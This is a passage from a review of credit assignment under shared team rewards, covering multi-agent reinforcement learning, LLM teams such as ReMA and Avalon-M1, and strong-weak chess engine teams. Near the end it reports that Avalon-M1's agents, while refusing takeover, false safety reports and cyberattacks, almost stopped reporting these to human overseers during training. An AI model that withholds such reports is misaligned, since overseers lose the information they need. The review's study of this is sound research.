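Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′ | hᵢ) Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, a′))

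The sum runs over the agent's possible actions a′, and Q is the expected return.

In the soccer example, both methods stop rewarding the weaker player for wandering while its partner scores, but both still favour a pass over a shot by 0.30 goals.

A difference reward requires knowing the result of something that never happened. Sunehag and colleagues note that this can be impractical because it takes knowledge of the whole system's state. COMA instead estimates the missing results with a critic, so it depends on how accurate that critic is.

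Malenfant and Richards (2025), in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, placed two agents in a small grid world with one key and a locked door for each agent. An agent gets a small reward for opening its own door, and both get a larger reward if both doors open. To earn the larger reward, the first agent has to drop the key after using it, but the second can't tell that the first has dropped it.

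With every method tested, including COMA and value decomposition, trained agents reached the joint reward less often over ten runs than agents acting at random. Under COMA and value decomposition, the agents almost stopped dropping the key, and even their individual rewards collapsed. Agents trained with independent PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update, still opened their own doors but seldom left the key for their partner. This is a form of domination, since one agent holds a resource that the other needs.

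The agents did no better when told whether they held the key and whether their door was open. Telling them their own last action helped only the plain policy-gradient agents, which then reached the joint reward far more often than chance. COMA still failed. Part of the reward in this task is individual, so it isn't a clean test of shared reward, but it shows that methods designed for credit assignment can do worse than a much simpler one, even in a very small environment.

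### Simple learners on StarCraft

Results from the standard StarCraft battles are the strongest evidence that simulated teams don't always leave agents idle. In 2020, de Witt and colleagues reported that independent PPO did as well as or better than leading methods that learn a joint value for the team. In 2022, Yu and colleagues reported that MAPPO, a version of PPO with a critic that receives information about the whole battle, was also competitive with those methods. Neither independent PPO nor MAPPO calculates what each soldier contributed.

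These tests do make idleness less likely in some ways. Zhong, Kuba and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that both methods use one network for all the agents, and sharing a network also helped to prevent laziness in the mazes. They also describe the agents in these battles as mostly homogeneous. An extra soldier who shoots usually helps to win a battle, so few soldiers are redundant.

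A shared network can't be the whole explanation, because Zhong and colleagues got comparable or better win rates on StarCraft with separate networks. Their agents update one after another, so each can adapt to its partners' latest changes. A small game shows why updating in turn matters. Two agents earn 2 if exactly one of them acts, earn nothing if neither does, and lose 1 if both do. If each acts 30% of the time, an agent averages 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1 by acting and 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 by waiting.

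If both agents switch to the better action at the same time, both act and the team loses 1. If one switches first, the other learns to wait because its partner now acts, and the team earns 2. The team does best in this game when one agent works and the other is idle, so an idle agent can also mean that coordination has worked.

Sharing a network is less helpful when agents need to do different things. In a task with several types of agent, *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) reports that independent learners did well both in training and with teammates they had not trained with, while agents with one shared network did poorly in both. The rewards varied a lot with the random starting positions, so the comparison is less certain. Zhong and colleagues also found that their methods' lead over conventional ones grew as the agents became more different.

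### When a division of labour pays

Team reward can also make agents take on work that earns them nothing directly. In *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) used Cleanup, a game in which six agents earn one point for each apple they pick. Apples grow only if someone cleans a polluted river, and cleaning earns no points. The researchers split the agents into teams that shared their rewards equally and ran each arrangement eight times.

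Free-riding was worst when each agent kept its own reward. Hardly any agents cleaned, and in one typical run five lived off the work of a single cleaner. When all six shared one reward, usually four cleaned and two picked. With two teams of three or three teams of two, the population tended toward two cleaners and four pickers, which earned the most.

Measuring contribution by apples would have made the cleaners look lazy. The warehouse rule would similarly have misjudged a robot that had to sweep the floor. Different agents became cleaners in different runs, as you would expect if the agents start out equal and chance decides who takes which job.

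*Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (Radke, Larson and colleagues, 2023), from the same group, examines why large teams do worse. In its simplest test, agents could collect a reward in one place only after an agent had visited another place to make it available. A lone agent earned 25.2% of the best possible reward because it never learned the value of the unrewarded visit. A pair earned 66.5% because an agent making that visit often received a share of what its partner was collecting at the same moment.

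Larger teams improved less, and sometimes got worse. In Cleanup, a team of four had one cleaner in the upper half of the river and one in the lower. A team of six had three cleaners, two of which mostly cleaned the same stretch. Radke and colleagues prove that as a team grows, its members' average reward depends less on any one member's actions. Each member of these teams received the average reward instead of the total, which changes only the scale when team size is fixed. Separate rewards would avoid the noise that comes with larger teams, but they can leave agents badly coordinated, as *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026) points out.

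A productive division of labour can still be unequal. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) reports a resource-collecting experiment in which averaging rewards over all the agents gave the highest total but left one agent always collecting the least valuable resource. That agent wasn't lazy, because it was still contributing. Individual rewards and a reward designed for fairness spread the gains more evenly but produced less in total.

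In *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025) worked out which rewards make it best for equally able agents to behave differently. In their model, each agent divides one unit of effort among several tasks. An inner function turns the agents' efforts on a task into a score, and an outer function combines the scores into the team's reward.

The answer depends on how the inner function responds to uneven effort. The function is Schur-convex if a task's score is higher when the same total effort is spread less evenly among the agents, and Schur-concave if the score is higher when effort is spread more evenly. If the inner function is strictly Schur-convex and the outer function rises with every task's score, a team of specialists beats any team of identical agents, unless the identical agents would do best by all working on a single task.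 Specialists have no advantage if the inner function is Schur-concave.

Being different is not the same as being idle, and the same framework can be used to separate the two. With two agents and two tasks, the best possible rewards are:

| Score for each task | Team's reward | Both agents behave alike | Agents may differ | One agent is idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest effort | Lowest score | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
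| Highest effort | Highest score | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average effort | Average score | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Lowest effort | Lowest score | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the top row, each agent should take one task, and the team loses half its reward if either stops working. An agent can idle without lowering the team's reward only in the second row, where one agent working on one task is enough. A reward that favours specialists therefore does not necessarily allow idling without a loss, although a third agent could idle in the top row without lowering the reward.

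Amir and colleagues trained four agents on four tasks, and the gains from specialisation matched the theory. The theory also predicted which rewards would favour specialists in simulated navigation and in a game of tag with two chasers and two runners.

### Teams that start unequal

In most of these experiments the agents start out equal, so the results provide little evidence about the effect of a lasting difference in ability. They show that training can turn two equal agents into a busy one and an idle one. If an initial gap in skill has the same effect, the weaker agent should become the idle one in nearly every run, whereas with two equal agents, each should become the idle one about half the time.

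One of the 2017 mazes, Checkers, did make the two players unequal. One player earned the team 10 points for an apple and lost it 10 for a lemon, while the other earned or lost only 1. A wall of lemons stood between the players and the apples. The best plan was for the 1-point player to eat the lemons in the way and leave the apples to its partner. Sunehag and colleagues found that a shared network, which had helped a lot in Fetch, caused problems in Checkers because the players' values differed by a factor of ten.

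Fu, Ai and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Heterogeneous Agent Cooperation via Multiagent League Training*, argue that in teams with different types of agents, a type with few members gets less experience and noisier estimates, so it falls behind. The more common types then tend to learn to manage without its help, as can also happen when an agent learns slowly.

The test was a simulated battle in which each side had two support drones, four ground units with missiles and four with short-range weapons. The training method keeps up to five frozen earlier versions of the team. In 90% of episodes, an older version controls one type of unit and the current version controls the others. The current units also receive a number indicating how good the older version was, so they can learn to behave differently with a weak partner than with a strong one. Over four runs, the resulting teams won 98.1%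 of their battles on average. A tuned version of QMIX, a more flexible form of value decomposition, won 88.0%, or 91.8% when given specially designed information about the battle.

Fu and colleagues also used the frozen versions to find out which role was holding the team back, by replacing one type of unit in the fully trained team with an older version. Replacing the drones with nearly untrained ones cut the win rate by 90% on average, far more than replacing the missile units did. But the drones learned quickly. When the older versions came from teams that already won more than 40% of their battles, replacing the short-range units usually lowered the win rate most, because their role was the slowest to learn. The role holding the team back was therefore the one that was hardest to learn at that stage, and it changed during training.

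These tests vary a partner's skill by varying its age, and all the units in a team still learn together. Very few experiments set one agent's skill on purpose. Only one from 2025 and 2026 appears to do so, and none appears to make one agent learn faster than its partner. *One Policy, Many Bodies* (2026) comes close. It has teams of two to four simulated figures carry a table together, but it varies their bodies rather than their skill.

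The one experiment is a simulated hospital. Ekpo, La and colleagues (2025), in *Skill-Aligned Fairness in Multi-Agent Learning for Collaboration in Healthcare*, trained teams of three workers to give a patient chest compressions and, in a longer task, rescue breaths as well. Some teams were uniform and others were specialised, with different skills for different workers. In a further version, compressions used up energy, so the workers had to take turns. The success rates over four runs were:

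| Method | Compressions, uniform | Compressions, specialised | Breaths, uniform | Breaths, specialised | Compressions with fatigue, uniform | Compressions with fatigue, specialised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| MAPPO | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Value decomposition | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
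| QMIX | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.60 |

Without fatigue, differences in skill hurt the independent learners badly, while value decomposition lost only six percentage points on each task. With fatigue, independent learners and MAPPO did better in specialised teams, perhaps because the need to take turns kept every worker involved. But MAPPO's rise from 0.02 to 0.97 when the task gains an extra constraint is odd, and four runs are too few to support a strong conclusion.

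Success rates also don't show who did the work. The experiment tests whether unequal teams succeed, but it can't show whether a strong partner keeps a weaker one from becoming more skilled, because the simulator fixes each worker's skills. A weaker worker can still learn to stay out of the way.

Ekpo and colleagues also tried changing the reward, subtracting a penalty for unfairness:

penalty = λ [α × workload inequality + (1 − α) × skill mismatch]

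Workload inequality is the Gini index of the number of subtasks each worker does. Skill mismatch is the share of the best available skill that the team wastes by giving subtasks to less skilled workers. λ sets the size of the penalty, and α sets how much an even workload matters compared with a good match.

Suppose two agents share two subtasks, and the stronger agent has skill 0.9 on both while the weaker has 0.3. If the stronger agent does everything, the mismatch is 0 and the inequality is 0.5. If they do one each, the inequality is 0 and the mismatch is 1 − 1.2/1.8, or about 0.33. Sharing the work has the lower penalty when α is above 0.4; below that, leaving it all to the stronger agent does. When one agent is better at everything, the designer has to decide how much skill to give up for a more even workload.

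## What happens when language models are trained on one team reward?

Language models that work in a team can often do each other's jobs. A model that can plan a solution to a mathematics problem can usually write it out as well, so the task is close to substitutable, and substitutable tasks are where a good partner weakens an agent's learning signal most. Nearly all the experiments so far use equally able models, often one model in several roles, though one pairs a strong model with a much weaker one. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how roles become unequal under a team reward than about what happens to a weak partner.

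### A planner that does its partner's work

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied an existing system called ReMA, in which two roles take turns on a mathematics problem. A planner breaks the problem up, sets goals and comments on progress. A reasoner does the calculations and gives the final answer. Both roles use the same model weights and differ only in their instructions. Training uses a version of GRPO, a policy-gradient method that samples several attempts at a problem and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Every turn in an attempt, by either role, gets the same credit, which depends only on the final answer.

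After training, the reasoner often returned blank replies or repeated what the planner had written, and the planner did almost all the reasoning. To measure how much a turn affected the next one, Zhang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to that whole turn, in every layer, and compared its predictions for the next turn with and without the block. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the predictions are identical and grows as they differ. A reply that only copies the planner should score close to zero, because the planner can still read the original text.

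Before training, both roles substantially influenced what came next. During training, the reasoner's influence rose slightly and then fell to almost nothing, while the planner's grew.

On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the untrained pair got 75.0% right and the trained pair 74.4%. Adding an instruction not to give trivial replies brought the trained pair to 75.6%. These differences are tiny, since 0.6 percentage points is three problems. Over seven benchmarks, training raised the pair's average from 50.2% to 52.0%. The same model trained to work alone is a better comparison, and it averaged 55.1%. With a 14-billion-parameter model instead of a 7-billion-parameter one, the pair trailed the single agent by only 0.8 points. The pairs earned less than they could have, so they seem to fail the first test for distortion.

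The two roles started with equal ability, and the planner's only advantage was that it writes first and can put the whole solution in the plan. Sharing a network had prevented laziness in the Fetch maze, but it didn't here. The reasoner can't fall behind in skill, because it uses the same weights that solve the problem in the planner's role. Instead, the model learned to do little when given the reasoner's instructions.

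### Why short exchanges may win

Zhang and colleagues trace the imbalance to a detail of the training objective. ReMA divides each turn's contribution to the update by the number of turns in the exchange, so that long exchanges don't dominate training:

gₜ = Zₜ / T

Here T is the number of turns and Zₜ is what turn t would contribute without the division. Take two exchanges that begin the same way and earn the same final reward, a short one with T_S turns and a long one with T_L. The short one gets the larger update at turn t whenever

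‖Zₜ(long)‖ / ‖Zₜ(short)‖ < T_L / T_S

If one exchange has two turns and another has six, each turn in the shorter one counts three times as much, other things being equal. Early in training, exchanges with a lazy reasoner took fewer turns. A correct answer from a lazy exchange therefore got more reinforcement than one that both roles had worked on.

However, this can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues also say that a short exchange is penalised less than a long one when both fail, but their inequality implies that it is penalised more. GRPO's credits average zero over a group of attempts, so if short and long exchanges are right equally often, the extra reinforcement for short successes and the extra penalty for short failures cancel on average. Lazy exchanges probably needed some other advantage at first. Long exchanges may go wrong more often, in which case any reward for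 correct answers would favour short ones. Earlier work by Laban and colleagues found that models do worse when a task arrives over several turns than in one prompt.

The repair drops the division by T and adds a small bonus for turns that influence what follows. The bonus is averaged over similar turns in other attempts so that an odd choice of words doesn't decide it. The repair also lets the reasoner discard its earlier replies and start again. The reasoner gains from a restart if removing those replies makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely.

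With the repair, both roles' influence grew during training. Accuracy on MATH500 reached 78.4%, and the average over the seven benchmarks rose to 58.4% for the smaller model and 62.5% for the larger one, beating the single agent with both. When Zhang and colleagues restored the division by T but kept the other two parts of the repair, accuracy fell by 1.6 to 7.5 points on all four benchmarks they checked. Removing the influence bonus instead lowered accuracy by 1.8 to 10 points. Some of these benchmarks have only 30 or 40 problems, but the direction is consistent, so the division probably does harm even if the theorem doesn't fully explain how.

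The influence bonus can reward a turn that changes what follows without improving it, like the bonuses that Liu and colleagues used in simulated games. The influence bonus has only a tenth of the weight of the final answer, which limits the harm.

ReMA's training also became unstable, and its reward dropped to zero after about 150 steps while the repaired system kept improving. The idle reasoner could cause this collapse because the planner needs it to submit the answer and so can't earn the reward alone.

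### Crediting a model for the difference it makes

In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a Thinker writes reasoning and a Solver reads it and gives the final answer. On MATH500, some Solvers did better alone than with their Thinker. A shared reward gives the Thinker little chance to learn that its messages are hurting the Solver, because GRPO compares those messages only with one another. Unless the Thinker happens to write an empty message, it learns only which message does the least harm.

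Counterfactual credit should address this. The Solver also answers the problem without help, and the Thinker's credit is the pair's reward minus the reward the Solver earns alone. If a correct answer earns 1, the Thinker gets 1 when only the pair is right, −1 when only the unaided Solver is right, and 0 when both are right or both are wrong. This method doesn't work for the Solver, since removing it leaves no answer. The Solver's reward instead combines its accuracy with and without the Thinker's help. The weight on accuracy with help is one half if the Thinker has contributed nothing on average, and rises as the Thinker contributes more.

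Li and colleagues then compare the Thinker's credits within each problem, as GRPO does with ordinary rewards, which removes most of the benefit. The Solver's average success without help is the same whichever message the Thinker wrote, so it cancels out, and only chance differences between individual solo attempts remain. Suppose the Solver gets a problem right in all four attempts with the Thinker and in two of four attempts alone. The method matches each joint attempt with one solo attempt, so two of the Thinker's messages earn 1 and two earn 0. Training then favours the two that earned 1, although all four messages led to the right answer and none affected the solo attempts.

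The results are mixed. With GRPO, counterfactual credit beat shared reward in 13 of 18 comparisons over four models. On MATH500, it scored 1.0 to 2.2 points higher with every model. On AMC23, a contest set of 40 problems, the effect ranged from a gain of 15 points to a loss of 12.5. With GSPO, a related method that adjusts its updates by whole responses instead of single words, counterfactual credit won four comparisons, lost three and tied three across two pairs of equally matched models. Each result comes from a single run, and counterfactual credit used more computing because of the solo attempts. Any real gain may come from the Solver's reward, which no longer depends only on the team's result.

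In a different test, Li and colleagues trained pairs of models with counterfactual credit and then removed the Thinker. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 61.0% to 56.4% for a pair of 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, from 53.4% to 52.0% for a Llama pair, and from 77.6% to 76.0% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen pair. The Thinkers helped somewhat, but the Solvers in the larger two pairs got about 97% as many problems right without them, which is close to carrying. This may not be typical of shared reward, because these Solvers also earned reward for working alone.

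### A strong model with a weak one

The same study includes the only direct test in this group of a large gap in ability. OLMo3-7B, a strong model for its size, worked with the much weaker Qwen2.5-1.5B. All the trained pairs below used GSPO, and the figures are percentages of problems solved:

| Benchmark | Two Qwen, shared reward | Unequal pair, untrained | Unequal pair, shared reward | Unequal pair, counterfactual credit | Two OLMo, shared reward |
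|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 57.8 | 73.6 | 87.2 | 87.0 | 87.0 |
| AIME25 | 6.7 | 20.0 | 33.3 | 36.7 | 30.0 |
| AMC23 | 42.5 | 52.5 | 72.5 | 80.0 | 82.5 |
| Gaokao2023 | 46.2 | 55.3 | 69.1 | 68.3 | 73.3 |
| MinervaMath | 16.2 | 20.2 | 27.9 | 30.2 | 27.9 |

On MATH500, replacing one of two strong OLMo models with a weak Qwen model made almost no difference to the score after training. The unequal pair scored 87.2% and the two OLMo models 87.0%, a difference of one problem. Two Qwen models scored only 57.8%, so the OLMo model must account for much of the unequal pair's score.

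Li and colleagues don't say which model was the Thinker, so it is hard to tell whether OLMo carried Qwen. If OLMo was the Solver, it may have learned to ignore Qwen's reasoning and answer alone, which would be a clear case of carrying. If OLMo was the Thinker, it may have written out the whole solution for Qwen to copy. Qwen would then have added no mathematics, but the pair would still have needed it to submit the answer correctly. Or Qwen may have learned to do something useful, whichever role it had.

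On the other benchmarks, it is less certain that OLMo fully carried Qwen. The unequal pair still trailed the two OLMo models by 10 points on AMC23 and about 4 on Gaokao2023. Either Qwen was still hindering OLMo, or a second OLMo added something that Qwen couldn't.

Li and colleagues removed the Thinker only in equal pairs. Removing it in unequal pairs too, with each model tried in each role, would show how much the weak model contributed. Training OLMo alone for the same time would be another check. The researchers also didn't test Qwen alone after training, so it is unclear whether Qwen learned less than it could have.

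Counterfactual credit raised the unequal pair's score on AMC23 from 72.5% to 80.0%, or from 29 to 32 of the 40 problems. A different method, in which the models rate their own and each other's contributions and the ratings slightly adjust the reward, reached 82.5%, or 33 problems. Counterfactual credit also raised scores on AIME25 and MinervaMath but slightly lowered them on MATH500 and Gaokao2023. It might help unequal pairs, but a difference of three problems in a single run is weak evidence.

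### Separate weights for separate roles

A weak reasoner or Thinker might develop better with its own weights. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026) compares this arrangement with one set of weights for every role. The researchers trained teams of Qwen3 models at three sizes on mathematics and programming. Every member received the team's reward, and the teams had one of three structures:

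- a generator writes an answer, and an evaluator criticises it and may ask for a revision;
- three generators answer independently, and an aggregator chooses or combines their answers;
- an orchestrator makes a plan, three workers carry it out, and a synthesiser writes the final answer.

A model with 1.7 billion parameters trained alone solved 49.9% of the mathematics problems and 19.4% of the programming problems. The table shows the best accuracy each team reached during training. The last column is for a team that combined the model trained alone with untrained models in the supervising roles.

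| Structure | Task | Untrained | Joint training, separate weights | Joint training, shared weights | Model trained alone, then put in the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator and evaluator | Mathematics | 28.7 | 60.0 | 52.7 | 49.1 |
| Three generators and aggregator | Mathematics | 31.2 | 50.9 | 46.5 | 50.5 |
| Orchestrator and workers | Mathematics | 32.1 | 55.5 | 52.7 | 58.9 |
| Generator and evaluator | Programming | 12.2 | 25.8 | 19.0 | 18.4 |
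| Three generators and aggregator | Programming | 11.6 | 19.0 | 18.0 | 20.0 |
| Orchestrator and workers | Programming | 14.9 | 22.7 | 20.5 | 19.5 |

Across all sizes and tasks, all 36 trained teams did better at their peak than before training. Teams with separate weights reached a higher peak than teams with shared weights in 16 of 18 matched comparisons. They also beat the single trained agent in 15 of 18 cases, compared with 7 of 18 for teams with shared weights. Each team was trained only once, so small differences mean little.

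Joint training helped the generator and evaluator most, whose jobs differ and depend on each other. Three generators doing the same job gained almost nothing from training together rather than alone. This fits the distinction between complementary and substitutable tasks, although the experiment wasn't designed to test it.

Using separate weights for each role had a drawback late in training. The three generators still shared one set of weights, and because they worked on the same problem for the same reward, their updates pushed those weights in similar directions. In one team of 1.7-billion-parameter models, a measure of how far behaviour was moving rose 29-fold for the generators and 1.2-fold for the aggregator. The generators' answers also got longer, with the share hitting the length limit rising from 9% to 28%, and accuracy then fell.

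Sharing one set of weights causes a different problem. The role that writes the most text, or acts most often, has the largest effect on the update, and its habits can spread to the other roles. Some evaluators started solving the problem again at length instead of judging an answer. An aggregator began writing long justifications instead of briefly naming its choice. This is a mild form of domination, because one role's way of working displaces another's. Measuring activity would not reveal it, since the affected agents become more active.

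### Training only the coordinator

The developers of Kimi K2.5 avoided these interactions by training only the coordinator. According to Zarov and colleagues, they cited the difficulty of assigning credit and instability in training. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) calls Kimi the clearest public example of a trained coordinator. Kimi K2.5 can manage up to 100 workers and 1,500 coordinated steps, and its successor, K2.6, can manage up to 300 workers and 4,000 steps.

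Freezing the workers makes learning simpler for the coordinator because its partners stop changing. It can learn how reliable each kind of worker is and assign tasks accordingly. Frozen workers can't learn to be lazy, but they also can't improve. The coordinator may also learn to avoid a weak worker that would have become useful with practice.

Methods that train every agent usually either rely on a reward for the whole team or estimate individual contributions, and fine-grained estimates are still uncommon. In a collection of 84 works up to May 2026, including benchmarks and older foundations, Zhang found only one that explicitly estimates how much a single message contributed to the result. Ten mainly used a shared reward, and fifteen used a mixture of reward types.

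### Training the whole organisation

Avalon-M1, published in November 2026, shows that joint training on a collective reward can work at a much larger scale. The model has 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active at a time, and was trained in 147 environments, with episodes that grew to more than five hours. Its CEO agent and specialists share files and write to each other on a message board.

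Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. After training, Zarov and colleagues compared the organisation of eight specialists with the same model working alone. The organisation did better on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, and its average across all 16 was 3.6 points higher. On a set of hard mathematical proofs, it scored 39.0%, compared with 23.8% for the single agent. It did worse on some programming tasks. Nemotron 3 Super, a model trained from the same base model by another method, lost 2.7 points on average when placed in the same organisation. Avalon-M1's gain therefore appears to depend on its training.

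Much of the gain came from doing more work. When a single agent had to write as many words as the whole organisation, it recovered about four fifths of the organisation's gain. Eight agents working separately, with another copy of the model choosing the best answer, scored about as well overall as the organisation. The organisation's main advantage was speed. It took about a third as long as the single agent that wrote as much, and a little over half as long as the eight separate agents.

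Two features of the training discouraged the CEO from doing the other agents' work. The first was the deadline, because if an agent working alone can't finish in time, a second agent helps even if it is no better at the task. The second was a direct penalty for leaving specialist positions unfilled, which Zarov and colleagues added to force the model to learn to work in an organisation. The penalty makes Avalon-M1 a less pure test of shared reward, since without it the CEO might have hired fewer specialists and done more of the work itself.

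The organisations also became more hierarchical. In software-building tasks, lead roles such as "Lead Engineer" grew from about 1% of hires to 11%. The lead did much of the building itself. It made twice as many productive tool calls as the other specialists and spent 6.5% of its calls on coordination, compared with 31% for the rest. The share of plans that split the building work among several specialists fell from 71% to 36%, while the share with one main builder and others who tested and reviewed the work rose from 22% to 49%.

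The testers and reviewers, like the river cleaners in Cleanup, look lazy only if their contribution is measured the wrong way, in this case by lines of code. A good review can save the team from a serious mistake, and the share of organisations in which one member reviewed another's work grew from 40% to 67%. The share of runs in which specialists planned or offered help to a teammate also rose, from 10% to nearly 60%.

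Still, larger organisations got less from each extra member. Lines of code grew in proportion to N^0.41, where N is the number of specialists, so eight specialists wrote about 2.3 times as much as one. The exponent was 0.66 on open-ended tasks (about 3.9 times as much code) and 0.31 on tasks with a fixed specification (about 1.9 times). Coordination took up 12% of working time with one specialist and 30% with eight. Some specialists may have been close to redundant, particularly where the amount of useful code was fixed. But lines of code are a crude measure, and Zarov and colleagues didn't estimate what each agent contributed to performance.

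These results are good evidence that a team reward without individual credit can produce a useful division of labour. They don't test unequal ability, because every agent has the same weights. A CEO and the lead it hires are the same model with different job titles, so the organisation can reassign work between them later without losing any skill. That might not be true if a strong model were paired with a weak one, because the weak model could lose the chance to improve.

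The researchers also report no comparison of Avalon-M1 with a single agent trained on the same environments with the same amount of computing, or with a version whose specialists stayed frozen, so it is hard to tell how much joint training added. Each training step used at least 200 groups of 16 attempts, and batches this large may also matter because they help with the noise that a shared reward creates. The researchers doubt that the method alone will work for hundreds of agents.

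### Cooperation and reports to humans

Training on a collective reward did not always make Avalon-M1's agents more cooperative. Zarov and colleagues tested them in a stag hunt, where eight agents each choose between a safe reward and a larger one that requires at least six of them to choose it. The share choosing the larger reward fell from 98% to 56% during training. The agents' written reasoning rarely became more selfish, but it expressed more worry that the others wouldn't cooperate.

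In a game where agents contributed tokens to a common fund, they gave 81% of their tokens at step 100, 31% at step 150 and about half by the end. When they could punish each other, they gave 94% to 97% throughout. A team reward may therefore teach agents to cooperate where the training environment makes cooperation worthwhile, without teaching them to rely on each other in general.

The researchers also tested whether agents would refuse to do harm and whether they would tell a human about it. There were three scenarios, each with 30 runs at ten points in training:

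| Scenario | Harmful action | Reports to humans at step 50 | Reports later in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control from a human committee | No agent did it | Every run | At most 7% of runs from step 100 |
| Signing a false safety report | At least 99% of engineers refused | 68% of engineers | 36–38% at the lowest point, 53% at step 200 |
| Joining a cyberattack | No agent took part | 77% of runs | 0–3% of runs from step 150, then none from step 186 |

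The agents kept refusing the harmful actions, but in the takeover and cyberattack scenarios they almost stopped reporting them. Reporting of the false safety document fell and then recovered, with no significant change over the whole of training. The agents usually still recognised the problem. In the cyberattack scenario, at least one agent considered alerting the evaluation team in 97% to 100% of runs up to step 180, and in 70% at step 200.

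This matters for the third test for distortion, which concerns aims outside the reward. A human overseer wants to know about an attempted cyberattack even if nobody joins it, but reporting one does not increase the organisation's reward. Zarov and colleagues suggest that training made the agents more insular because it never rewarded reports to anyone outside, and they plan to try rewarding such reports in later training. Their explanation is plausible, but without a similar test of a model trained alone, it is unclear whether the collective reward caused the decline or other reinforcement learning would have done the same.

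## Does a weak partner hold a strong one back?

A pair can also do worse than its stronger member would alone. This is unavoidable on a complementary task. If one agent succeeds 90% of the time and its partner 30% of the time, both succeed in only 27% of attempts. A weak partner should do no harm on a substitutable task if the team uses the right answer whenever either agent has it. But often the weak partner's mistakes affect the result because nobody can tell which answer is right, the partners have to take turns, or one has to act on the other's instructions.

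How successful a pair looks depends on what it is compared with. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, distinguishes augmentation, in which a person does better with an AI system than without it, from synergy, in which the pair does better than either member alone. A beginner with a chess engine's help wins far more games than they would alone, but the engine would win even more without the beginner.

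### Chess teams with a weak member

Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) put a strong and a weak chess engine on the same team in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*. The strong engine was Leela, a superhuman open-source version of AlphaZero with an estimated rating of about 3,050. The weak one was Maia, which imitates human players and was trained here on the games of players rated 1100, roughly the 20th percentile on the website Lichess. Teammates win or lose together, so the result of the game works as a shared reward.

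The teams played in two formats. In the coin-flip format, a fair coin flip before each move determines which teammate makes it, and the teammates can't consult each other. In "hand and brain", the strong engine names a type of piece, such as a knight, and Maia chooses which piece of that type to move and where.

A strong move can be a bad choice for such a team. Suppose an attack works only if the team finds the one right move five times in a row. Leela could find all five, but in the coin-flip format it has only a 1 in 32 chance of being picked to play all of them.

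Hamade and colleagues built three strong engines that take the weak partner into account:

- The look-ahead engine considers every possible result of the next two coin flips and picks the move with the highest average chance of winning. (In hand and brain, it averages over the moves Maia might make with each piece.) It needs models of its partner and opponents, but no training.
- The Maia-based engine searches through future positions using only Maia's own judgement of which moves are likely and which positions are good. It needs no extra training either.
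- The tuned engine is Leela after further training on 10,000 games between mixed teams.

Each engine then teamed up with Maia against Leela and another Maia. The table shows win percentages, counting a draw as half a win. The last column gives results for the coin-flip versions playing Leela one-on-one.

| Maia's teammate | Coin-flip format | Hand and brain | Ordinary chess against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
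| Look-ahead engine | 66.5 | 56.5 | 14.0 |
| Maia-based engine | 56.5 | 60.0 | 0.5 |
| Tuned engine | 55.0 | 55.0 | 12.5 |
| A second Maia | 7.5 | 27.5 | 0.0 |

All three engines beat Leela's team in both formats, although Leela beats them easily in ordinary chess. A good teammate for Maia has to play well and leave Maia in positions it can handle. The last row shows that being weak or similar to Maia isn't enough.

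In the coin-flip format, the look-ahead engine lost an average of 1.37 percentage points of win probability on each of its own moves, compared with 1.16 for Leela in the same games. But its Maia partner lost 3.37 points per move, compared with 4.21 for Leela's Maia partner. The look-ahead engine therefore gave up 0.21 points per move on its own moves and gained 0.84 per move on its partner's.

That advantage has two sources. The engine can help its own Maia by steering toward positions where a good move is easy to find, and it can set traps by steering toward positions where the opposing Maia is likely to make a mistake. Hamade and colleagues built a separate version of the engine for each strategy. The version that only set traps scored 62.5%, and the version that only helped its partner scored 57.0%. The headline score of 66.5% therefore depends heavily on having a weak opponent to trap.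 The 57.0% better reflects how much a strong agent gains by suiting its partner, so it is more relevant to tasks without an opponent.

Traps also seem to explain the best result in hand and brain. The Maia-based engine's choices made its partner's moves slightly worse than those Maia would have played alone. But when the engine overruled Maia's choice of piece, the opponents lost an average of 4.8 points on their next move, compared with 3.8 when Leela overruled its partner.

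Even the look-ahead engine couldn't remove most of the damage from Maia's moves, which still accounted for about 70% of the win probability its team lost. No mixed team played against Leela alone in the experiment, but Leela would almost certainly win, since it makes much smaller errors than Maia and would make every move.

### Choosing between two advisers

Taking turns forces a team to use the weak member's moves. A team that can choose whose advice to follow should do better. In "freestyle" chess tournaments from 2005 to 2008, people could play with a computer's help. These human–machine teams, called centaurs, consistently finished first even though the best programs were already superhuman.

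*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) simulated chess teams of a human and a machine. A stronger version of Maia, rated 1900, stood in for the human, and Leela without its usual search was the machine. When they recommended different moves, a manager chose between them. Neither player was trained for the team, but one of the managers learned from game results which player to trust in which positions.

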